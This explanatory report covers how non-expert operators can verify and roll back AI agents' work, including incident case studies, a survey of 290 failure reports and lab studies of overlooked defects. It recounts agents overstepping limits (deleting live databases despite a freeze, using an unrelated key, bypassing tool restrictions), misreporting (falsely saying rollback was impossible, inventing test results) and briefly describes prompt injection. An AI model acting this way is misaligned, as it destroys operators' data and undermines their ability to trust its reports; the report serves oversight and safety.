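# What non-expert operators need to run AI agents safely: verification, rollback and knowledge of how agents fail

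## What it means to run an AI agent

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools that change things outside the conversation. A chatbot can explain how to dispute an invoice, while an agent with access to the right accounts can find the invoice, pay it and write to the supplier without human input between steps. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and move records between systems, and private users give them everyday errands.

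An agent's operator is the person who sets it up, gives it access and answers for what it does. Many operators now have no training in software engineering or security. They use low-code tools, which replace most of the programming with a plain-language description, a form or a diagram. These non-expert operators still have to check whether the agent did the job and repair what it got wrong, and both tasks require some knowledge of how agents fail.

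### The cycle of action

The model at the centre of an agent produces only text, so it cannot open a mailbox or move money on its own. It needs surrounding software, called the harness. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) describes the harness as the layer through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools and produces effects outside itself.

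*Sapien* (2026), a paper on enforcing rules for agents, describes the cycle an agent runs in. The harness gives the model the task and the history of the run so far. The model either replies with a tool call, which is a request to use a particular tool with particular inputs, or decides that the task is complete. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the history and passes everything back to the model. This repeats until the model stops or the harness reaches a preset limit. Some tools only gather information, such as one that reads an email, while others have side effects, such as one that executes a bank transfer.

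An AI agent chooses its own steps as it works. *Building effective agents*, an early guide for developers from Anthropic, distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer sets the sequence of steps and the model carries out some of them. A workflow that handled Monday's invoices properly will follow the same steps on Tuesday, but an agent may not. Most business systems combine the two, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). An operator may therefore not know which steps are fixed and which the model chooses each time.

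During a run, the model learns about the outside world only through what its tools return. If the payment tool returns "accepted", that shows the bank has accepted the payment, but not whether the firm owed the money. If the model misreads a figure in the second step, the mistake stays in the history and errors compound as later steps rely on it. The model also writes its closing message to the operator from this history, so the message will tend to repeat the mistake.

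### An example: the invoice agent

A hypothetical office manager at a twenty-person firm knows her suppliers well but has never written a program. In a low-code tool, she types that every morning an agent should read the new invoices in the accounts mailbox, enter them in the payments spreadsheet, pay what is due, and send each supplier a confirmation. She connects the agent to the mailbox, spreadsheet and bank account, and switches it on.

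One Tuesday, three emails arrive. The cleaning company asks for 240, the paper supplier for 1,150, and the firm that services the printers for 3,900. The printer firm's email is a reminder with a copy of an invoice she paid by hand two weeks ago, but the agent treats it as a new invoice.

| Step | What it changes | If the step was a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the emails and attachments | Nothing, apart from marking the emails as read | Nothing worth undoing |
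| Adds three rows to the spreadsheet | The firm's own file | Erasable: delete the rows or bring back yesterday's version |
| Moves the emails to a "Processed" folder | The firm's own mailbox | Erasable: move them back |
| Pays the three suppliers | Money leaves the firm | Offset only: the supplier sends a refund or a credit |
| Writes to the three suppliers | What people outside the firm know | Neither: nobody can make a supplier unread a message |

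The table simplifies, because whether an action can be undone depends on what exactly went wrong. The printer firm is honest and will return the 3,900. That refund is a compensating action, a new action that offsets one nobody can erase. If the third email had come from a fraudster, there would be no one to ask for a refund. A mistaken email saying "we have paid you" does little harm, and a second email clears it up. But if the agent had attached the whole spreadsheet, with every other supplier's prices in it, a second email would not help. Even the spreadsheet rows can be cleanly erased only until a colleague copies the total into a report.

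Still, whether an action stays inside the firm is a decent first guide to whether it can be undone. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, which sells a "rewind" function for agents, warns that bank transfers and actions beyond a company's own control are harder to undo. Even small tasks can have irreversible effects. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), which advises households and small businesses on cyber security, cites an assistant that was booking gym classes for its user and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not reverse it.

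### Where the operator's decisions enter

The model receives the task as text at the start. If the manager writes "Pay what is due", the model has to work out what counts as due. The manager could instead write a procedure that tells the model to look up each invoice number in the spreadsheet and stop if it is already there. IMDA notes more generally that an agent given a detailed procedure has fewer decisions to make than one told to use its own judgment.

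Accounts and keys determine what the tools can reach. A key is a string of characters that gives software access to an account, much as a password gives a person access. The quickest way for a manager to set up an agent is to connect her own mailbox and bank login, but the agent can then do roughly whatever she can do there. IMDA recommends that each agent have its own identity, linked to a named person or department, and no more authority than the person who authorises it.

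Permissions are checked after the model chooses an action and before a tool carries it out. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) describes products in which the user can mark each type of action as always allowed, needing approval, or blocked. For example, an agent may be free to read a calendar but need approval to send an invitation. If an action needs approval, the operator receives a permission prompt, a request to approve the action before the agent carries it out. The manager might let her agent read emails and fill in rows unattended, but require a prompt before every payment and outgoing message.

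Firms with technical staff can make these choices more systematically. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handled password resets alone, with a sample audited every two weeks. An engineer had to sign off on corrections to the links between systems, and people continued to handle security changes. The office manager has to weigh the same factors in her head, probably while hurrying through a settings page.

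She also has to decide whether the first runs will use the real mailbox and bank account or copies of them, and whether to back up the spreadsheet first. Both precautions protect her much less if she takes them after the agent has started.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) distinguishes four forms of oversight work, based on interviews with software developers. The manager can set limits and settings in advance, plan with the agent by reading and correcting its proposed steps, watch the run as it happens, or review the results afterwards. An agent may also hand a decision back unprompted. In Anthropic's example, an agent filing travel receipts finds a hotel charge above the nightly cap and asks whether it should fetch the expense policy. This helps only when the agent notices a problem, and it did not notice the one with the printer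 invoice.

### Verification, rollback and failure literacy

Verification means finding out, from evidence other than the agent's own report, whether the agent did what the operator asked and nothing else. On that Tuesday the agent's summary reads "three invoices processed, three paid", which is accurate but doesn't reveal that one payment was a duplicate. The operator could find the duplicate within a minute by comparing the bank statement with the list of earlier payments. But the double payment is a silent failure, a wrong result with no error message or other visible sign, so nothing prompts her to check the statement.

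Asking the agent to explain itself does not count as verification. IMDA cautions that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did. Checking the "nothing else" part of the definition is also harder than it looks, because the manager would have to search for changes she has no reason to expect, such as in the sent folder or in parts of the spreadsheet unrelated to today's invoices.

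Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state after an unwanted change. In the example, rollback works for the spreadsheet and the mail folders but not for the money or the messages, for which she can at best take compensating actions.

Failure literacy means knowing how agents fail, how to spot each failure and how to respond to it. Any bookkeeper would recognise a duplicate payment, but prompt injection is less familiar. An attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will process, and the model may follow them as though they came from the operator. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes phishing emails that lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The invoice agent reads mail from strangers every morning, so its operator needs to know about this kind of attack. One sign would be an action that nobody requested, such as a forwarded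 message. A sensible response is to cut off the agent's access before working out what it sent.

Verification, rollback and knowledge of how agents fail are each of little use without the others. Operators can't roll back an error they haven't noticed, and delay makes rollback harder because old versions expire and suppliers close their books. An operator who does not know that agents misreport will trust the agent's summary and never check the bank statement. That operator also may not try a rollback that would work if the agent says it is impossible. In July 2025, an agent from Replit, which sells a tool for vibe coding (having an AI system write software from plain-language requests, with little or no human review of the code), deleted a founder's database and told him that the data could not be restored. IT Brew reports that this was false and the data was recovered, but someone first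 had to doubt what the agent said.

The manager's ability to roll back an action determines when she has to verify it. If she can restore the spreadsheet, she can check it on Friday, but she has to check a payment before it goes out. IMDA names permanent deletion, outgoing communications and payments as points for human approval, and two of the invoice agent's four actions are on that list. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency suggests that government bodies provide for human intervention in irreversible or high-risk actions.

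### Limiting the damage beforehand

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. The *least privilege* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes this access as "the minimum necessary to accomplish assigned tasks". The invoice agent would have access only to the accounts mailbox and one spreadsheet, and could prepare payments for a person to release at the bank.

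The manager can write "never pay more than 2,000" in the instruction, but that only adds text to the model's input, and the model may not follow it, whereas a 2,000 cap at the bank holds whatever the model does. IMDA prefers hard limits of this kind, especially for riskier actions. Here, the cap would also have stopped the 3,900 payment and produced an error message, making the silent failure visible.

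A sandbox is a closed environment in which an agent can act without reaching anything outside it. The manager's sandbox might hold copies of last month's emails, a dummy spreadsheet and a payment tool with no bank behind it. A related safeguard is to separate test systems from live ones. The firm's money and suppliers depend on the live system, while the test system is a copy on which mistakes do no harm. This separation depends on which keys the agent has, because an agent working on the test spreadsheet can still make real payments if it has a key to the real bank account.

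IMDA advises testing under conditions close to the real ones, and, in its guidance on the open-source assistant OpenClaw, deliberately attempting forbidden actions to see whether the restrictions hold. The manager needs no programming for this. She can put an invoice that she has already paid into the test mailbox and see what happens. (She does have to think of it, and a person who can list the awkward cases in advance already has a fair amount of failure literacy.)

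A checkpoint is a saved state to which a system can return. It covers only what someone chose to save, which for the manager is probably the spreadsheet and certainly not the bank balance. Restoring Monday night's version on Wednesday also erases whatever colleagues entered on Tuesday. And the saved copies offer little protection if the agent's own key allows it to delete them. A less disruptive approach is to keep changes separate until someone has reviewed them. The consultant CJ Combs described such a setup to IT Brew, for a cleaning company whose agent updates job records from forms that employees upload. Because the agent might overwrite a good record and cause incorrect payouts, a second agent collects new records in a buffer folder, where an employee can undo a change.

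### Who the operators are, and what the evidence can show

Operators fall roughly into three groups. Professional developers usually work with tools that record every change to the code and can restore an earlier version. Technical founders build their company's product themselves, often by vibe coding. They know what a database is and may read some code, but may have no training in keeping a live system safe. People without technical training, like the office manager, know their own work but see only the software's screens.

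Much of the evidence comes from developers. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 of them, of whom 13 had at least seven years of programming experience and 12 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. They chose experienced users partly because such users are the most likely to understand the technology's limits, and they expect everyone else to have more difficulty. That is plausible, but they did not measure it, and non-developers may have an advantage when an agent works on a subject they know. IMDA worries that people who vibe code lack the expertise to review the code they get, but the office manager only has to review invoices, and she knows that the printer firm bills once a quarter.

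The kinds of evidence differ in what they can establish. Incident reports show that a failure can happen and often how, but they give no rate because nobody counts the runs that went well. The account also tends to come from the person who lost the data or the company that sold the tool. In a laboratory study, researchers can plant an error and count how many people notice it. However, the task is artificial, a limit that Dhanorkar and colleagues point out in much of the research on oversight, and participants usually have nothing of their own to lose. Interviews reveal how people work and why, but cover few people. Surveys record what people say they do, and usage records show what they clicked, not whether they understood it. A security audit can count the flaws in an application but can't establish whether anyone exploited them. Technical tests measure whether a check or an undo function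 works under set conditions, without showing whether operators will remember to switch it on.

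## Incidents in which agents destroyed data

Three incidents are documented well enough to follow step by step. They happened on Replit's platform in July 2025, at the course provider DataTalks.Club in February 2026, and at the software firm PocketOS in April 2026. In each, an agent deleted a live database that nobody had asked it to touch, and the data was later recovered. The operators all work in or around software and had resources that most office managers lack (one wrote to his cloud supplier's chief executive within ten minutes), but the mistakes that led to the deletions were more ordinary.

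### Replit and the rollback that worked

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's agent and posting about it on social media. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who work in business software. Fortune calls him both a tech entrepreneur and a software engineer, so it is hard to tell how much training he had. The agent was working on the development, or test, side of the project, but it could also change the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

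The project was under a "code and action freeze", and the agent had explicit instructions to do nothing without human approval. It ran the commands anyway and wiped the data. Evidently nothing in the software enforced the freeze. Lemkin seems to have learned of the deletion from the agent, but the reports don't specify how long afterward. When questioned, the agent wrote that it had panicked when its queries returned no results. That may not be the real reason, since a model's account of its own behavior can be wrong.

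The agent also told Lemkin that rollback would not work in this case, but it did. Fortune reported that he recovered the data "manually", while Replit's spokesman, Patrick Purvis, credited the platform's checkpoints in comments to IT Brew. The two accounts may well describe the same recovery, since a person can restore a checkpoint by hand. Purvis attributed the false answer to hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce fluent statements with no basis in fact.

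The model may have written that answer without checking the system. The product's help pages, version history and support staff are better sources of information about undoing a change. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's claim and found out that it was wrong.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced three changes: automatic separation of development and live databases, improvements to rollback, and a planning mode that lets users discuss work with the agent without risk to the code. Purvis later added that the agent now searches Replit's documentation before it answers questions about restoring data. The separation is the strongest of these fixes because it should hold whatever the model does. Searching the documentation only makes a false answer less likely. The descriptions of these fixes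 all come from Replit.

### DataTalks.Club and the old state file

Alexey Grigorev is an expert who runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data skills online. In an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he admits to some embarrassment because he teaches Terraform, the tool that did the damage. Terraform creates and removes cloud servers and databases to match a written description, and it records everything it has built in a state file. Terraform can delete anything listed in that file, and without the file it works as though nothing exists yet.

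In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev writes that on the evening of 26 February he was moving a second, smaller website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code running the Terraform commands. The agent had advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform, but he overruled it to save perhaps 5 to 10 dollars a month. He had also recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Fortune (2026) identifies this "small setup mistake" as the root cause.

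With no state file, Terraform started to build everything from scratch. Grigorev saw a suspiciously long list of new resources and stopped the run, but it had already created some duplicates. He told the agent to find and delete only those. While it worked, he copied the old Terraform folder, including its state file, onto the new machine. He did not notice when the agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one. The agent then said that deleting through Terraform would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates one by one. That sounded logical, so he let it continue. The state file now listed the course platform, so the command removed the platform's servers, network and database, along with two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards.

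He discovered the deletion when he opened the course site and found it down. AWS took a snapshot of the database every night at 2 a.m., but the automatic snapshots had disappeared along with the database. The control panel still listed the last backup as an event, but he couldn't open it. Around midnight he upgraded to a higher tier of support, which added about 10% to his bill, and AWS replied within about 40 minutes. Its staff could see a snapshot that wasn't visible to him, and they restored the database from it 24 hours after the deletion. One restored table had 1,943,200 rows.

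A permission prompt would probably not have saved Grigorev's data, because he read the agent's message before the fatal command ran, understood it and saw no reason to object. He did not have a list of what the command would delete. Terraform can print a plan of its changes beforehand, and Grigorev now reads each plan himself and runs the commands by hand. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, writes that none of Grigorev's new precautions involve changes to the agent, but Grigorev writes in his own post that he switched off all its permissions. He also set up backups that Terraform does not manage, and a nightly routine that restores the latest copy and checks that the database answers a simple query. Before the accident, he had assumed that his backups would work and had never fully tested a restore.

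### PocketOS and the backups that survived

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted data belonging to PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use to handle bookings, payments and vehicles. The firm's founder, Jer Crane, published an account on X the next day, which the web-hosting firm ETC Maryland reprinted. The agent, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 in the programming tool Cursor, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials. To get past the problem, it set out to delete a volume, a unit of storage that PocketOS rented from the cloud company Railway. It looked for a key, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent Railway a single delete command, all in nine seconds.

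The volume held the live database. PocketOS kept its test system separate from the live one, as good practice requires, but the key gave access to the live system anyway. The firm had created the key to manage web addresses, and Crane says nothing on Railway's screens warned him that it could also delete live storage. Railway also kept each volume's backups on the volume itself. It disclosed in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes the backups, but Crane says this information was buried.

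Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion. The newest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, his customers had no records of the people who came to collect cars, and he spent the day helping the businesses rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything else.

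On 27 April Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports. Abdelwahab claims on Railway's own blog that the customer is back "with all their data", but the message from Crane that Tom's Hardware quotes does not mention whether anything was missing. Techzine writes that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months, and Chandler says the firm fell back on the three-month-old copy, but both accounts repeat how things stood when Crane first posted. "All backups deleted" was true of every recent backup that Crane could see and that the key could reach. Railway also kept off-site copies for its own emergencies, such as a fire or a failed data centre, which the agent could not reach.

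A supplier's emergency copy may not help every customer, and other Railway customers could not count on the same rescue. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before Crane's. It is unclear from the thread whether an agent deleted it. A Railway employee answered that deletion by that route was immediate and permanent. In a second thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a children's science-education business cited the PocketOS case and asked for the same treatment. A command inside the database had deleted its data but left the volume intact, and the reply described the two cases as "two very different scenarios".

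Railway already had a 48-hour grace period for volumes deleted through its website. The agent deleted the volume through Railway's API, which had no grace period. Railway has since extended the 48-hour period to API deletions.

### The dispute over blame

Crane was angriest at his suppliers. He wrote that he had paid for the most capable model on offer and had put explicit safety rules in the project's settings. Afterwards the agent listed the rules it had broken. He concluded that written rules are only advice to a model and that enforcement has to be built into the systems it connects to. He argued that Cursor advertised protections that failed. He criticized Railway for deleting data without confirmation, issuing keys with unlimited powers, storing backups beside the original, and giving no clear answer about recovery. Railway had been promoting a way to connect agents to its platform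 the day before the accident. He wanted confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, keys limited to one purpose, backups kept elsewhere, and published recovery times.

His critics answered that he was responsible for protecting the data. ETC Maryland, which sells hosting with off-site backups, remarked in introducing its reprint that "nobody cares as much about your data as you do" and faulted PocketOS for not keeping frequent copies outside its provider. Readers commenting on Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) mostly agreed, and one called the incident a failing of PocketOS first and a warning about Railway second. In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a customer called sungkhum asked whether the company would fix the weaknesses that had made the loss worse.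 One reply said that other people would be fine as long as they didn't leave a key in a "random file". Railway's spokeswoman, Sarah Bedell, told Chandler that the culprit was a "rogue customer AI" holding a token with full permissions.

Abdelwahab also defends Railway on technical grounds, pointing out that automated programs have long relied on an interface that carries out valid commands immediately, and that the agent got the same response as any other program. This defence is fair but limited. A confirmation prompt would not have helped much, because the agent could have answered yes. A delay before the deletion becomes final works better, and Railway chose that approach.

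The critics are right about the copies, because Crane would have lost only a morning if he had stored the previous night's data somewhere the agent had no login. Their criticism about the key is weaker. He could hardly guard against a power he couldn't see, and customers in the same forum thread were asking for keys with narrower powers. Someone like the office manager is in a worse position than Crane, because she can't judge how a supplier has built its keys and is unlikely to find the sentence in the documentation about where the backups are stored. She can still keep a second copy of her spreadsheet in an account the agent can't open, and she can ask the supplier what would remain, and for how long, if someone deleted everything in her account.

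### Photographs, lecture notes and a television season

In February 2026 the investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works on the files of a personal computer, to organise his wife's desktop. According to Mint, the agent asked for permission to delete temporary Office files, and he agreed. It then deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs. The files were not in the trash, because the agent had deleted them with system commands that bypass it. The deletion had already synchronised to the family's other devices, there was no Time Machine backup, and recovery programs found nothing. Apple support then directed him to an iCloud feature that restores files deleted within the last 30 days, and he used it to recover tens of thousands of files.

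The permission prompt did not protect Davidov, because the agent carried out a different deletion from the one he approved. Synchronisation is no substitute for a backup, since it spread the loss to every device within moments, and only a separate feature of the same service reversed it. Davidov was relieved that the agent had reported the mistake immediately, because otherwise the 30-day recovery period might have run out before anyone missed the pictures.

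Of the operators in these incidents, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, is the closest to a non-expert. He asked Claude to update the page numbers in a set of old lecture notes and went to lunch. NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* reproduces the message he found when he returned. In it, the agent reported that it had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of class notes and had not restored them, and it asked whether he could recover them from Dropbox. It had also found one wrong page reference but had not corrected it. Dropbox keeps earlier versions of files, and Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* confirms that Baude recovered everything. Unlike Lemkin's agent, this one reported accurately what it had done and correctly suggested how to recover the data.

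The third case may not belong in this section, because the broadcaster denies that AI was involved. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing anonymous sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had erased the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge*. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* repeats the paper's estimate of several hundred days of lost work. The broadcaster, TV4, postponed the premiere from 22 November to 2027. Its explanation changed over the following hours, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. TV4 first blamed a technical fault and said it knew nothing about AI. Its programme director then denied that an agent had acted on its own and named Mastiff's failed backup as the main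 problem. Finally, TV4 attributed the loss to the "human factor" at Mastiff and ruled out AI. The "human factor" could include a person giving an agent too much access, which would fit Aftonbladet's report, but nobody has produced evidence that would settle the question. Both sides agree that the edit is gone and the raw footage survived.

### The cases side by side

| Case | What the agent could reach | Separation from live data | Copy outside the agent's reach | Time to notice | Recovery |
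|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | The live database | None that held | Replit's checkpoints | Not reported | Data restored |
| DataTalks.Club | All the cloud systems that Terraform managed | None: the new site shared the live set-up | A snapshot that only AWS could see | Soon after the deletion | Complete, after 24 hours |
| PocketOS | The firm's storage at Railway, through a stray key | A test system, which the key bypassed | Railway's off-site copies; the firm's own three-month-old copy | Within ten minutes | Complete by Railway's account, about three days later |
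| Claude Cowork | Files on a family computer | None | iCloud, for 30 days | Moments: the agent reported it | Tens of thousands of files |
| Law professor | Old notes and the current syllabus | None | Dropbox's earlier versions | On return from lunch | Complete |
| Swedish television (agent's role denied) | Reportedly the production server | Unknown | None for the edit: the backup failed | Not reported | None of the edit; raw footage survived |

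In the five cases where the data was recovered, a supplier held a copy that the agent could not reach. Grigorev, Crane and Davidov did not know these copies existed until their suppliers told them. The operators also noticed the loss while the copy still existed, because a dead website or an empty folder is easy to spot. If an agent overwrote forty rows in a spreadsheet, the operator might not notice before Dropbox or iCloud deleted the good version at the end of its retention period.

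Some of these accounts are better supported than others. Lemkin's and Crane's suppliers confirmed the deletions, and Crane and the supplier disagree about little except who was to blame. Grigorev's account rests on his own word, but he blames himself and gives times and row counts. Davidov's rests only on his posts, and Baude's on a post and a screenshot. That is no reason to think they made anything up, but it means nobody else has examined the instructions the agents had or the commands they ran.

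### An analysis of 290 reports

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that damaged or leaked files or could have done so. ("YOLO mode" is users' name for a setting that approves every action automatically.) Of these, 205 came from GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government list of software vulnerabilities. Claude Code accounted for 97 reports, OpenAI's Codex for 61 and Cursor for 37, though these figures partly reflect how many people use each product.

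The team sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrations of a possible attack and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label the whole set, and then reviewed its output. Among the incidents and attack demonstrations, overwritten files were the most common damage, at 44%, followed by deletion at 39% and leaked secrets such as passwords at 17%. Overwriting is also harder to spot, because a file with the right name is still in the right place. In 42% of cases, the harm reached beyond the project folder where the agent was supposed to work.

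In the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as though nothing had happened in 68% of cases. It recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and made false statements, such as inventing test results or recovery steps, in 11%. Many of the well-known stories instead include a confession, which may be because confessions make popular posts. A person who has read only those stories might expect an agent to report its own accidents.

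Recovery was also worse than the famous cases suggest. Of the reports that covered recovery, 40% described a loss that nobody could fully reverse, and in more than half of those everything was gone. Another 29% described losses that took substantial work to repair, such as restoring from backups, and 31% described losses that were easy to fix. The easy fixes often took one command in Git, the version-control system programmers use to record changes to code. People without Git need a document service that keeps old versions, as Baude had.

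For the causes, Zhong and colleagues used all 290 reports, and one report could have several.

| Where the fault lay | Cause | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model (168) | Took a wrong action | 130 |
| | Did not follow the user's instructions | 56 |
| | Followed an attacker's hidden instructions | 21 |
| Harness (218) | Protections failed | 147 |
| | Fixed rules that suited the task badly | 130 |
| User (105) | Approved everything automatically | 80 |
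| | Faced a prompt that did not show the effect | 31 |

Non-experts can understand many of the wrong actions. Agents deleted files that users had asked them to archive or rename. One agent, told to delete only the files it had created, deleted all the project's code. In 28 reports, the user's instruction had been dropped from the model's input because the harness, the software that runs the model, shortens the history of a long session to make room. A rule given early in a session may therefore be missing later, and a better model would not help.

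The harness figures matter most to someone choosing a product. In 77 reports, the agent got around a restriction on its built-in tools by running a system command that did the same thing. Blocking particular commands also works poorly, because there are many ways to delete a file. People also remove protections that get in the way of the job. One Cursor user switched off delete protection so that the agent could delete some duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The paper's remedy is a filesystem that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them.

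These reports were about programming tools and came mostly from people able to describe a fault to the tools' developers. An agent could easily make the same mistakes with an office manager's files. The proportions may not carry over, since she would be using different products, would probably have fewer ways to recover, and might not know where to report the problem.

### What the reports leave out

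Neither the famous cases nor the 290 reports give a failure rate, because they don't include a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong. The same is true of a count that Chandler cites from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which found 698 cases of covert, deceptive or unrequested actions by AI systems between October 2025 and March 2026. People are also more likely to report a wiped company database than a file they restored in a minute, so the 40% figure for unrecoverable losses is probably too high for accidents in general.

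Public records can also leave out later recoveries. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-written entry in its incident monitor, lists the loss of all backups and "significant data loss" but doesn't mention the recovery. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* likewise doesn't mention that Grigorev had his data back in a day. A count of losses based on such entries will include some that lasted less than a week.

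Expertise alone does not prevent such incidents. AI laboratories had their own in 2026, including the unintended actions in outside organisations' systems that The Insider mentions.

The bias that matters most for verification is that public reports undercount harm users never notice. In Zhong and colleagues' sample, 83% of the users whose awareness was on record noticed the harm immediately, 10% noticed later, and 8% did not notice at all. The cases in that last group appear only because security researchers reported them. An operator who never discovers that an agent has overwritten a file cannot report it, so the true share of unnoticed damage could be far higher than 8%, and public complaints cannot measure it.

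## Laboratory studies of whether people notice an agent's mistakes

Studies with planted mistakes can measure how many people miss them, how long people spend checking, and how sure they feel when they are wrong.

### What research on automation predicts

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, summarise her argument that when machines take over routine work, the people who used to do it become supervisors and lose the practice they need to step in when the machine fails. Later researchers found that people monitor a reliable system less closely, which the literature calls complacency, and that the more a system does by itself, the harder people find it to follow what it is doing. People may also accept a machine's recommendation instead of looking for evidence of their own.

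The office manager with the invoice agent could get out of practice and stop paying attention. She knows that the printer firm bills once a quarter because she used to enter its invoices by hand, but after two years of leaving them to the agent, she may forget. If the first few hundred invoices go through correctly, she will also have little reason to open the next one.

Dissanayake and colleagues heard similar accounts when they interviewed 12 students and professionals who regularly use AI. One had checked the system's work at first but stopped after it seemed reliable: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another became careful again only after an AI cited an article that did not exist. Some people skipped checks on purpose when they were short of time or little was at stake. Others realised only afterwards that they had stopped checking.

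### A test with planted defects

The team then asked 36 people aged 19 to 35 to write software with a coding agent. All of them knew some Python, a common programming language. Six rated themselves as beginners, 23 as intermediate and seven as advanced. Each person did six short tasks for what looks like a gym's booking system, such as working out members' bills or ordering a waiting list. The agent wrote the code, and the participant had to get it through a set of automatic checks before handing it in. Each person met each of these conditions twice:

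| Condition | The agent's code | The automatic checks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Meets the requirements | Pass |
| Silent defect | Breaks a less obvious requirement or fails in an unusual case | Pass |
| Visible failure | Plainly wrong | Fail, with a comment that explains the problem |

The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and that a pass did not guarantee correct code. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, reread the task and question the agent.

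Participants found and fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a usable outcome. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first half of the session, average confidence was 4.30 when people had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. An operator's confidence is therefore almost useless for judging whether she has missed something.

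Time separated the two outcomes better. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect once they had found it, so these figures don't show that another five minutes would have saved the people who missed one. Ratings of thoroughness also carried some information. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a full point higher, out of five, on the task where they caught it. (They gave the rating afterwards, though, and finding a fault would make most people feel thorough.)

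The team also recorded eye movements, heart rate and typing. The eye and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish people who caught a defect from people who missed it. Those who caught it spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that judged operators' attention by how busy they looked would therefore probably misjudge it.

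Participants with more programming skill resolved more of the silent defects, which fits what Dhanorkar and colleagues expected. Beginners resolved 16.7%, intermediates 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. But people who often handed multi-step tasks to AI did not check measurably more thoroughly or catch measurably more defects than those who did so less often. A sample of 36 is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the study found no evidence that operators learn to spot defects just by using agents a lot.

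A visible failure seems to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive because only six people contributed to the second figure and the two groups worked on a different mix of tasks. Still, the drop is what one would expect from research on complacency. It came after only one correct task, and a useful agent will complete many between failures.

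### Where the checking broke down

In 65 of the 71 cases where participants missed a mistake, they had done something beyond the compulsory checks. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each person got in their checking.

| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, such as rerunning the example provided | 23 |
| Looked for a specific problem, but not the one that was there | 5 |
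| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

The billing task illustrates the largest group of failures, the general checks. The program had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds as well. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose this error, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge of 50 followed by a refund of 50 would expose it, because the program would give 50 instead of zero, but a person has to think of refunds to run that test.

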